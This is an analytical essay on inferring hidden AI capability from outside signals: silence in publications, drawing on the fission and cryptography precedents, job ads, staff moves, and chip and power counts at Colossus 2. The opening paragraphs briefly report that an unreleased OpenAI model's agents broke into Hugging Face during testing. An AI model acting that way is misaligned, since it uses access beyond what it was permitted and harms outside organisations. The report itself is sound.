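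Accidents are harder to suppress when they affect another organisation. Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents, and OpenAI couldn't have prevented that report. But the information about the unreleased model came from OpenAI, which may have had no duty under state law to report the incident. If OpenAI had said nothing, the public would still have known about an attack, but perhaps not that it involved a model stronger than any on sale. A developer that isolated its tests properly would leave no outside victim to report an incident, so an absence of reports could mean either good security or weak models.

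Outsiders can fail to recognise even a public trace. Anyone could have read the benchmark results on GitHub, but the public learned that an unreleased model had posted them only when OpenAI explained it.

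## Silence in publications and hiring: fission, cryptography and AI

If a developer publishes no proofs and has no accidents, outsiders may still notice that papers on a subject have stopped appearing, or that the developer is advertising for a new kind of specialist. The best-known success of this method came in 1942, when a Soviet physicist concluded from missing journal articles that Western scientists were secretly working on an atomic bomb.

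### How American physicists stopped publishing

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released more than one neutron, these could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried in early 1939 to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing fission research. American groups agreed to hold back papers and leading British physicists promised support, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. As far as the team knew, only two refugees were promoting the pact, and they doubted that everyone would keep to it. They might also lose funding if someone else published first. In April they published an estimate of the number of neutrons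 per fission, which led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

A year later, individual physicists in the United States began to hold papers back. Szilard withheld his calculations for a nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi reluctantly kept quiet about his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made carbon suitable for a reactor. Louis Turner at Princeton delayed a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

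Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then set up a committee to do this systematically. He proposed it in April 1940, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's history of the bomb project, or around the beginning of June, according to Weart. Journal editors sent the committee their papers on fission. It approved the harmless ones for publication and circulated the rest among a limited number of researchers. The government was not involved. The withheld papers appeared in 1946 (APS News, 2024), the year Congress gave nuclear secrecy a legal basis.

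The committee hid the details well. Later in 1940, German experimenters wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. Germany then tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks Fermi's figure for carbon could conceivably have changed the course of the war. But anyone who followed the journals could see that the papers had stopped.

### Flerov's inference

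In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron hitting them. By 1942 Flerov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he came across some recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons in secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to resume research and build a bomb.

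Flerov knew how much fission research the journals should have contained. A review article of January 1940 had cited nearly a hundred papers on fission from the year since its discovery, so a complete stop was hard to explain by chance. He could also look for replies to his own discovery. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as saying that the complete lack of American response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. A general reader of the same journals would hardly have noticed that those replies were absent.

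German physicists had the relevant expertise, but they could see missing papers as an ordinary effect of war, because scientists in Germany, Britain and France had been withholding anything of even remote military interest since September 1939. Their mistake about carbon also made a reactor look harder to build than it was. In August 1945, several German physicists whom the British were holding near Cambridge at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

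American readers hardly needed to infer the secrecy, because TIME reported it during the war. It said that US scientific publications were under "voluntary censorship" and that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret. It also said that the leading physics journal, the *Physical Review*, was appearing once a month instead of twice because so little new research wasn't secret. This makes Flerov's inference look somewhat less secure, because fewer papers were being published across physics, and some nuclear papers would have gone missing anyway as physicists moved to radar and other war work.

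He was also lucky with the date. When Breit's committee started work in mid-1940, the government's uranium committee was barely active, and the physicists had stopped publishing largely because they were afraid of helping Germany. Anyone who inferred a large American weapons project from the silence that summer would have been wrong. By 1942 the same inference was right, but the silence didn't show how far the project had got. The Americans didn't run their first reactor until December of that year.

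The Soviet government did not have to rely on Flerov's reading of the journals, because its agents in Britain had been reporting on bomb research there since the autumn of 1941. The authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

### Hidden leads in cryptography

In cryptography, government agencies made several discoveries years before anyone outside did, and almost nobody inferred them from the lack of publications. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key encryption removes that need, because anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, and only the recipient's private key will decrypt it. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in January 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found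 a practical method in November 1973. Two months later Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a shared key over a line that others could tap.

American academics rediscovered all three results in 1976 and 1977 and published them. GCHQ made its own work public only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

The other example is differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking codes. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and works out parts of the key from how the encrypted versions differ. Designers at IBM found it in 1974 while working on the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES). The National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, already knew of it and wanted it kept secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli academics, published the attack in 1990. Don Coppersmith of IBM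 confirmed the company's earlier discovery in 1994.

| Discovery | In secret | In the open | Hidden lead | Earlier discovery made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Nearly 7 years | 1997 |
| Practical public-key method | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 3½ years | 1997 |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Nearly 3 years | 1997 |
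| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974; NSA earlier | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | At least 16 years | 1994 |

A hidden lead ends when someone else makes the same discovery. GCHQ kept Ellis's idea secret for almost 28 years but was ahead for less than seven. It also got little practical use from the lead, partly because the calculations were slow on the computers of the time. The lead in differential cryptanalysis was longer and more useful, because the NSA and IBM could use it to judge which ciphers were weak.

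GCHQ had never published its work on codes, so outsiders had no change in its publications to notice. With DES, they could see that information was being withheld, because IBM and the NSA refused to explain how they had chosen the fixed tables of numbers that the cipher uses to scramble messages. Many academics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables so that it could read other people's messages. Biham and Shamir's work showed instead that the tables made the cipher unusually resistant to differential cryptanalysis, and that most changes to them would have weakened it. For over a decade, the critics had correctly believed that the designers were withholding something but had been wrong about what it was.

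### How much silence should change an estimate

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this kind of evidence. It compares how probable the silence would be if a developer had made a breakthrough with how probable it would be otherwise:

likelihood ratio = P(silence, given a breakthrough) / P(silence, given no breakthrough)

An outsider can update an estimate by converting the starting probability (the prior) to odds and multiplying by the ratio. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has made a major advance, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If the company publishes nothing, and the probability of that silence is 0.9 with an advance and 0.6 without one, the ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The new odds are 0.64, which is a probability of 39%, so the silence raises the estimate by a modest nine points, even though it can feel sinister.

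With these numbers, a publication would be more informative than silence. The probability of a publication is 0.1 if there has been a breakthrough and 0.4 if there hasn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.25, and a publication would lower the estimated probability of a breakthrough from 30% to about 10%.

Flerov could infer more from silence because he thought that physicists with nothing to hide would have gone on publishing. If the probability of silence had been 0.9 with a weapons project and 0.1 without one, the likelihood ratio would have been 9, and a 30% estimate that a project existed would have risen to 79%. A German physicist who started from the same estimate but expected wartime silence with a probability of 0.8 even without a project would have reached 33%. The results differ only because of how often researchers are assumed to go quiet for ordinary reasons.

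Scientists have plenty of ordinary reasons for secrecy, and they have always kept unfinished work from rivals. In January 1939 Szilard saw a telegram from Paris saying that Joliot's experiments were secret, and assumed that Joliot had decided to hide work on fission. Joliot's group did soon turn to fission, but Weart thinks the telegram probably had nothing to do with it, because Joliot hadn't started the fission experiments when the telegram's recipient left Paris.

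If every developer stays silent regardless of what it has found, silence is as probable with a breakthrough as without one. The likelihood ratio is 1, and a 30% estimate stays at 30%. Universal silence also can't show which developer is ahead, because it changes the estimate for each by the same factor.

Counting each month of a long silence as separate evidence can also be a mistake. Someone who starts at 30% and multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each of ten quiet months would reach 96%. But if one decision by the company's lawyers explains all ten months, the tenth month adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

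A developer can weaken the evidence further by continuing to publish harmless work. Breit's committee approved some papers it considered harmless, and if it had approved more, Flerov might not have noticed anything.

### What AI companies still publish

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) counts AI preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The number with only industry authors rose from 822 in 2022 to 1,902 in 2024. Total output grew about as fast, so the industry-only share stayed just under 6%, though the study couldn't identify the affiliations behind roughly 30% of papers in either year.

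The count covers thousands of companies, most of them far from the frontier. A separate, less encouraging analysis found that AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion accounted for one in every 1,000 AI papers in 2025, and that more than half of these start-ups had never taken the leading role in a paper, according to a news report that (Roughly) Daily reproduces. The analysis omits listed companies such as Google and Meta, and it doesn't count blog posts, so it would miss the essay in which OpenAI published its perplexity chart.

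The subjects of published papers matter more than their number, because a company can publish more work on alignment and testing every year while withholding everything about how it makes its models more capable. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. Leading companies' safety and reliability research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release.

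OpenAI left the model's size, training computation and training methods out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. This was a noticeable break with custom by a company that was ahead at the time, but withholding such details has since become customary. Stanford HAI (2026), the institute that compiles the annual AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest systems.

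The most systematic measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their main models, what the models can do and how people use them. The latest edition is from December 2025, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated it as current in October 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 of 2023.

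Part of the fall since 2024 occurred because the researchers changed the index's indicators, raised the standard for several of them, and included some secretive companies for the first time. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic did not, so the researchers compiled its information themselves. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

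Companies disclose especially little about training computation and training data, which are among the most useful facts for estimating capability. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI all scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. This list allows a crude estimate of the likelihood ratio. It includes OpenAI but not Anthropic, the two leaders on Epoch's scores of August 2026, and five of the other 11 companies. The probability of silence is therefore 0.50 among leaders and 0.45 among the rest, a ratio of 1.1, which would raise an estimate of 30% to 32%. The sample is tiny and the dates don't match, but companies seem to withhold these facts whether or not they are leaders.

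Chinese companies could be a partial exception. The start-up analysis found that they consistently published more than American ones, and leading Chinese developers have generally released their weights. If one of them abruptly stopped, that would be better evidence than another year of little publishing from OpenAI. It would still be less clear than the silence Flerov noticed, because these companies already withhold a good deal. DeepSeek scored 32 on the transparency index and Alibaba 26, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with full information about its training data.

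A sudden silence on one subject might still be worth watching for if a company keeps publishing on most others, because ordinary caution would explain it less well than it would explain a broad silence. To notice the gap, an outsider would need to know how much particular researchers normally publish on particular topics, roughly as Flerov did for fission. A departure or a change of management could cause the same gap, and nobody seems to have tested whether such gaps have preceded advances in AI.

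### Job advertisements

Companies that hide their research still have to recruit, and most of them advertise. For *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) of Epoch AI read the positions open at leading developers in early March 2026 and learned a surprising amount about products. OpenAI had 15 openings for work on a consumer device, and the descriptions suggested it would be portable and battery-powered, with a camera and its own AI chip. Another 21 openings were for designing chips. Anthropic was hiring people to build long, realistic practice tasks for training agents, which suggests it expected its next improvements to come from this kind of training.

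Job advertisements can also reveal physical plans. In a similar study of Chinese companies, Epoch AI found a DeepSeek advertisement for a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia and one from its rival Moonshot that described combining rented computing with its own data centres.

None of this shows how capable an internal model is. A job advertisement describes work a company wants done, often long before there is a result, and the work may fail. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that one listing might lead to one hire, ten or none, and that 20 openings on a team could mean rapid growth or a team that doesn't exist yet.

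Safety jobs look more promising as evidence, but the number a company advertises probably reflects its caution. A company might seek a weapons expert when it finds that a model has become dangerous, but a cautious company would advertise before then, and a careless one might never do so. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was advertising for specialists in specific catastrophic harms, at salaries in the middle to upper $200,000s. A spokesperson said the company regularly hires such experts to test its systems before release.

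### Fewer researchers, or more salespeople?

If AI starts doing much of the research, a developer might recruit fewer researchers, and outsiders could perhaps see that in its job advertisements. In March 2026, research made up 12% of open positions at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share in sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

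These shares are easy to misread, because research's share of openings can fall while a company seeks more researchers. If a company has 60 research openings out of 300 one year and 70 out of 700 the next, the research share halves from 20% to 10%. Denain and Hutcheson attribute the growth in sales jobs to rising revenue and a still largely untapped market, which are enough to explain it without automated research.

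Even a real fall in research hiring would be ambiguous evidence of automation. The company might be short of money, or might prefer to spend it on chips. Automation could also increase hiring for a while, since a researcher who directs a hundred AI agents may be worth more to the company than one who works alone. Data on researchers' use of AI are better evidence than recruitment figures. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. But this is only weak evidence of how much faster the research goes.

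Total headcounts are weaker still, because they combine researchers with other staff. Apart from METR during its work at Anthropic, outsiders have also had only occasional totals and estimates.

### Staff moves

Investors, at least, treat departures as evidence. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a pioneer of chatbots, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, left Google DeepMind within 48 hours of each other. Google's share price fell by more than 5% the following Monday, which Fortune (2026) attributed to the departures. Researchers may leave because they know that a rival's internal models are better or that their own company's next model is disappointing. They may also leave for a better offer or to start a company, as Shazeer and Jumper's former colleague David Silver did.

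Publicly reported moves allow a rough check of whether hiring predicts which developer will lead. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 such moves between seven leading developers from January 2025 to August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, including 13 in June 2025. An outsider relying on these moves would have expected Meta to lead, but by August 2026 its best released model was more than six months behind the leader on Epoch's index. Meta may have had a better model in-house, and it might have been further behind without the new staff. Still, the simplest reading is that the moves showed how much Meta was willing to pay to catch up.

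Staff moves also affect concentration directly, because people take what they know with them. Even if a company forbids them to copy documents, they still remember which experiments failed. Frequent moves between rivals therefore make a long lead based on methods alone less likely. Cocks and Williamson, by contrast, worked for an agency whose staff could not take their discoveries to a competitor.

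Nobody appears to have published a proper test of whether hiring data is a good guide to AI capability. Denain and Hutcheson describe what companies advertised but don't check whether earlier advertisements had predicted later models. Epoch now keeps a daily archive of postings at OpenAI and Anthropic, so somebody could use the advertisements to record predictions before each release, then compare them with what the model can do. Meaningful results would take a long time, because the archive covers only two companies and they release only a few major models a year. Either company could also spoil the test by making its advertisements vaguer or recruiting privately.

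## Counting chips and electricity: the Colossus data centres

Companies can stop publishing and recruit privately, but they can't easily hide a large data centre. Satellites can photograph its rows of cooling fans, and its generators usually need a permit, which many local governments put online. Outsiders can use this kind of evidence to try to work out how capable a developer's models are. They have to estimate, in turn, how many AI chips exist, who owns or rents them, how much power they use, how much computation they do, how much effective compute that amounts to (computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), and what the resulting models can do. An error at any step affects all the later estimates.

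Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good test of the method because its owner has published figures that outsiders can compare with their own estimates. It belongs to SpaceX, which bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026.

### From chips to megawatts

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, publishes its revenue every quarter but not the number of chips it sells, so outsiders estimate that number by dividing chip revenue by an assumed price. If a quarter's chip revenue were $60 billion, a price of $30,000 would imply 2 million chips and a price of $40,000 would imply 1.5 million. Epoch AI makes estimates of this kind for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and other manufacturers. It calculates that running every AI chip sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts (GW), after multiplying the chips' own power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling.

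Epoch AI looks for data centres in news reports, permits and satellite images, because sales figures don't show where the chips went. In November 2025 its database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI computing delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A year later it estimated its coverage at 45%, with a 90% range of 30 to 78%. More than half of the world's AI computing may therefore be in places that Epoch AI hasn't found or doesn't track, including many sites below 100 megawatts (MW).

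Once Epoch has found a site, it identifies the cooling equipment and counts the units, because nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be twice or half what Epoch's model predicts, but in practice the model's results have been between 77% and 118% of reference values. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so for an estimate of 1,000 MW, the true figure would usually be between about 710 and 1,400 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for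 cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Average power consumption is also lower than capacity, typically 60 to 80% of it, according to Epoch AI. Thermal images from drones can help show whether a building is operating, but not what its chips are working on.

### How many chips are in Colossus 2?

The early estimates of Colossus 2 were accurate. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers on the site in August 2025 and inferred about 200 MW of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. SpaceX later told investors that its first cluster there had about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW.

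Satellite images can also expose exaggerated claims. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that an image published by Epoch showed only 350 MW of cooling. Epoch now thinks the site had 239 MW of IT power at the time.

By June 2026 this had risen to 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Dividing that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips the site can run. SpaceX's S-1 lists 440,000 chips at Colossus 2, with about 830 MW of server power, or 1.89 kilowatts (kW) each. Epoch adds 14% for other IT equipment, which makes 2.15 kW. At that rate, 946 MW is enough for 440,000 chips. Assuming 1.4 to 2.0 kW per chip instead would give between about 470,000 and 680,000, which is too high even at the bottom of the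 range. The 1.4 kW figure suits the older chips that make up most of Colossus 1, SpaceX's first Memphis data centre, which has more than 220,000 chips on a little over 300 MW. Newer chips need more power.

That agreement is circular, however, because Epoch's 946 MW appears to be the company's 830 MW plus 14%. The independent evidence comes from the equipment outside. Epoch estimated that the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, both within roughly 10% of the figure based on SpaceX's filing.

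The site has probably grown since. On 25 September Musk posted that Colossus 2 had 550,000 chips, and that another 220,000 would be fully operational the following week. Heffernan reports in *SpaceX* that the company's accounts gave 1.4 GW of "nameplate compute draw" for all its AI chips at the end of June. If Colossus 1 accounts for 300 MW of this and Colossus 2 for the rest, then at 1.89 kW a chip, Colossus 2 already had about 580,000 chips installed by then. Epoch may have undercounted, or some of those chips may not have been running yet.

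The newest power figure is harder to use. On 1 December, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) reported that the regional utility had connected the site to its grid. Musk said the connection would supply almost another gigawatt, but the utility didn't confirm this. Grid power could run more chips or replace the gas turbines, some of which SpaceX has agreed to remove. The headline figure of more than 1.2 GW could be either the IT power of 550,000 chips or the total power, including cooling, of a site with 440,000 chips.

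The name Colossus can refer to different sets of sites. SpaceX's *S-1/A* defines Colossus II as its data centres in both Memphis and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* reports Musk's forecast of about 1.2 million chips by the end of 2026, but the forecast covers five buildings or sites, two of which were not yet open in early November.

### Ninety days of computation

The computation a site can do in a given time is

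operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Epoch's figures for Colossus 2 imply a peak speed of 5 × 10^15 operations a second per chip in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch believes most frontier training runs use. At that speed, 440,000 chips would do 1.7 × 10^28 operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds).

No developer gets close to running its chips at full speed, because they sit idle until data arrives, other chips finish or researchers decide what to try next. xAI's utilisation was about 11% across some 500,000 chips, according to an internal memo reported by The Information. A researcher at a rival called this appallingly low but said most of xAI's competitors found it hard to get past 40%. The table applies both rates to several possible chip counts.

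| Chips at Colossus 2 | Operations in 90 days at 11% | Operations in 90 days at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 440,000 (SpaceX's S-1) | 1.9 × 10^27 | 6.8 × 10^27 |
| 470,000 (946 MW at 2.0 kW) | 2.0 × 10^27 | 7.3 × 10^27 |
| 550,000 (Musk, September) | 2.4 × 10^27 | 8.6 × 10^27 |
| 680,000 (946 MW at 1.4 kW) | 2.9 × 10^27 | 10.6 × 10^27 |

Uncertainty about the number of chips changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.5, and uncertainty about utilisation changes it by a factor of 3.6. Satellites help narrow the chip count, but the public knows xAI's utilisation only because somebody described a confidential memo to journalists.

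A training run of 10^27 operations would be about two orders of magnitude larger than GPT-4's. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quoted an Epoch analyst, Josh You, who in late 2025 didn't expect a new run of that size until 2027. With 440,000 chips, Colossus 2 could finish one in about 13 days at 40% utilisation, or 48 days at 11%. Outsiders can't tell whether it has done so, because a site can run many jobs at once and they can't see how its owner divides the chips between training, experiments and serving customers. Estimates can differ widely even for models already on sale. In 2025, some people suggested that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 operations, while others put the figure nearer 10^26.

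### Soviet uranium and the Urals power grid

The CIA faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when it wanted to know how much uranium the Soviet Union was enriching for bombs. Enrichment plants then used gaseous diffusion, which consumes enormous amounts of electricity, and a plant's output was proportional to the power it used. The main plants were in closed areas of the Urals, and Soviet censors treated the region's electricity supply as secret.

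Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how Charles Reeves, a power engineer, got round this. In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the control room in Sverdlovsk that managed the Urals grid. A diagram on the wall showed power stations, transmission lines and substations. The censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the picture.

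Reeves recognised the Kama hydroelectric plant from the way its transmission lines connected, which he had seen in a Soviet trade journal, and could then identify the neighbouring stations. He checked the number of generators on the diagram against what a British delegation had seen at two of the power stations, and traced lines through the forest on photographs taken from balloons. He measured 102 miles along a railway, the published length of a line "to Sverdlovsk", and found that it ended at the enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk instead. He recalled using 103 references from newspapers and technical journals, along with reports from returned prisoners of war.

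In April 1959 he estimated the plant's power supply at 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the plant three months later, and detailed study of the images showed that his estimate was about 10% too high. Epoch expects larger errors in most of its estimates today.

The power estimate was less useful than its accuracy suggests. According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, by 1965 American intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the electricity going into the diffusion plants but was very uncertain how efficiently they used it, and so how much uranium they produced. American intelligence also missed the Soviet move to centrifuges, which were much more efficient. The Soviets had started a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957, at the same site whose power Reeves would soon measure accurately, and had a full industrial plant operating there by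 1964. In an estimate that year, American intelligence judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the diffusion plants were so large.

The same thing could happen with AI. An outsider could know a data centre's electricity supply to within 10% and still miss a new training method that makes training several times more efficient.

The Soviets also chose sites to help hide their work. Igor Kurchatov, the atomic project's scientific director, wanted the first plutonium complex beside a lake so that it wouldn't need cooling towers, whose steam would have revealed it. Some Amazon data centres have no obvious outdoor fans, so Epoch can't apply its cooling model to them, although Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter. A developer can't stop satellites from photographing its buildings, but it could use less conspicuous cooling, spread its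 chips over many small sites or rent them from someone else.

### Owners, tenants and DeepSeek

*Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* warns that a data centre's location doesn't necessarily show who uses it, since customers can rent the chips remotely. SpaceX, for example, rents all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Epoch lists xAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, and the start-up Reflection AI has rented chips there since July. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by measuredai, reports that Cursor used the site for reinforcement learning on its own model. Google agreed to rent about 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October.

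An outsider who credited every chip in Memphis to xAI would overestimate xAI and underestimate two of its strongest competitors. By Musk's September count, SpaceX had 780,000 chips at the two Colossus sites, and Anthropic's lease on Colossus 1 covered 230,000 of them, or 29%. Most of the leased chips were older and slower, so they provided only about 17% of the peak computing power. They may also be less useful for training. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Colossus 1's mix of chip types was poorly suited to training Grok, and that Anthropic was using the site to run finished models. These leases are public, but the details of such arrangements are often secret.

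Foreign capacity adds more uncertainty, because most of the sites that Epoch tracks are American and permits are harder to find in many other countries. The Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 6 November, Epoch cut its count of one type of chip there by 11%, from 118,000 to 104,700, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

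The dispute over DeepSeek's chips in early 2025 was much larger. In the technical report on its V3 model, the Chinese developer said that it had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for the final training run, for a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost less than $6 million, which many readers took as the cost of building a frontier model. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the same generation, 24 times as many. Some critics alleged that these included large numbers of H100s, which the United States had banned from export to China.

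The two figures don't contradict each other, because DeepSeek was describing one training run, and said the cost excluded earlier research and experiments, while SemiAnalysis was estimating everything the company could use. But outsiders had no way to check either figure. DeepSeek had little reason to publicise chips that American law forbade it to buy, and its American rivals could use a large stock to argue for tighter export controls. Outsiders couldn't settle the question with satellite images, because 50,000 chips of that generation need only about 70 MW and can be spread across several rented buildings.

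### When more computation doesn't mean a better model

Even if outsiders knew exactly how much computation went into each model, they could still rank the models' capabilities in the wrong order. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025, to general disappointment. GPT-5 followed in August and was OpenAI's best model at the time, but Epoch estimated that it had used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier generations of GPT had each used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before.

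A shortage of chips was part of the reason. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 operations would have occupied about half of them for three months, while the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. OpenAI had also found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning improved its models with less computation. By contrast, xAI put an exceptional amount of computation into Grok 4, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

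Effective compute is meant to account for this. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the computation, a developer that adopts it has tripled its effective compute without buying anything. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (95% range: 5 to 14 months). This makes algorithms 2.8 times as efficient each year (range: 1.8 to 5.3). Other estimates go up to about six times a year. All these estimates cover the whole field and come from published models, so we can learn little from them about what one developer has found in private.

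The effective compute of two developers with identical chips could therefore diverge without any outward sign. If one improves its algorithms threefold a year and the other sixfold, the second will have twice the effective compute of the first after one year, four times after two and eight times after three. The first would have to double its number of chips every year to keep up.

A rough calculation suggests that a twofold difference in compute represents about three months of progress in capability. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year. If algorithms also improve three to six times a year, effective compute grows by a factor of roughly 13 to 27, or about four to five doublings. The best public ECI score has been rising by 14 points a year, so each doubling corresponds to 3 to 4 points. This assumes that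 effective compute explains all the growth in ECI, which GPT-5 gives some reason to doubt. But even a three-month difference is several times the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2026. The problem has also arisen in practice, since METR found that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration.

### Two kinds of concentration

Chips and power are a fairly good measure of how concentrated computing resources are. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the three largest sites in November were the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW, Colossus 2 with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. These estimates have an error factor of 1.4, too large to establish which site is biggest, and the Colossus 2 figure may already be out of date. But they do show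 that several companies have sites of around a gigawatt and that no known site is ten times larger than the rest. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and has been held at different times by Anthropic and Amazon, Microsoft, and Meta.

The main difficulty is deciding whether to credit capacity to the company that owns it or the one that uses it. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceX own much of the capacity, but Anthropic uses New Carlisle, all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, so it has much more computing power than the list of owners suggests. A Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration would be quite different depending on which count it used. The count by user is more relevant to who can build the best model, but unlike the count by owner, it depends on private contracts.

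Counting chips and electricity is a poor way to measure how concentrated capability is. On Epoch's August scores, xAI and DeepSeek were both six to eight months behind the leader, although xAI's parent had one of the two or three largest data centres in the world and DeepSeek, on any estimate, had a small fraction of that capacity. xAI might have had a much better system in-house, but its 11% utilisation is a simpler explanation.

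The errors also compound. Suppose outsiders know a developer's usable chips, its utilisation and the efficiency of its algorithms each to within a factor of 1.4, which is optimistic. If the errors are independent, the developer's effective compute is uncertain by a factor of about 1.8, and the ratio between two such developers by about 2.3. By the rough conversion above, either developer could then be three or four months ahead without outsiders detecting it. Outsiders can say with more confidence that a company with a few thousand chips is unlikely to be secretly far ahead of everyone, unless it has found an algorithm as important as the centrifuge was to uranium enrichment.

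### Compulsory reporting

Governments could replace some of this guesswork by requiring companies to report. US President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also told anyone who acquired a computing cluster able to do 10^20 operations a second to report its location and total computing power. Colossus 2 can do 22 times that many. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule making the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

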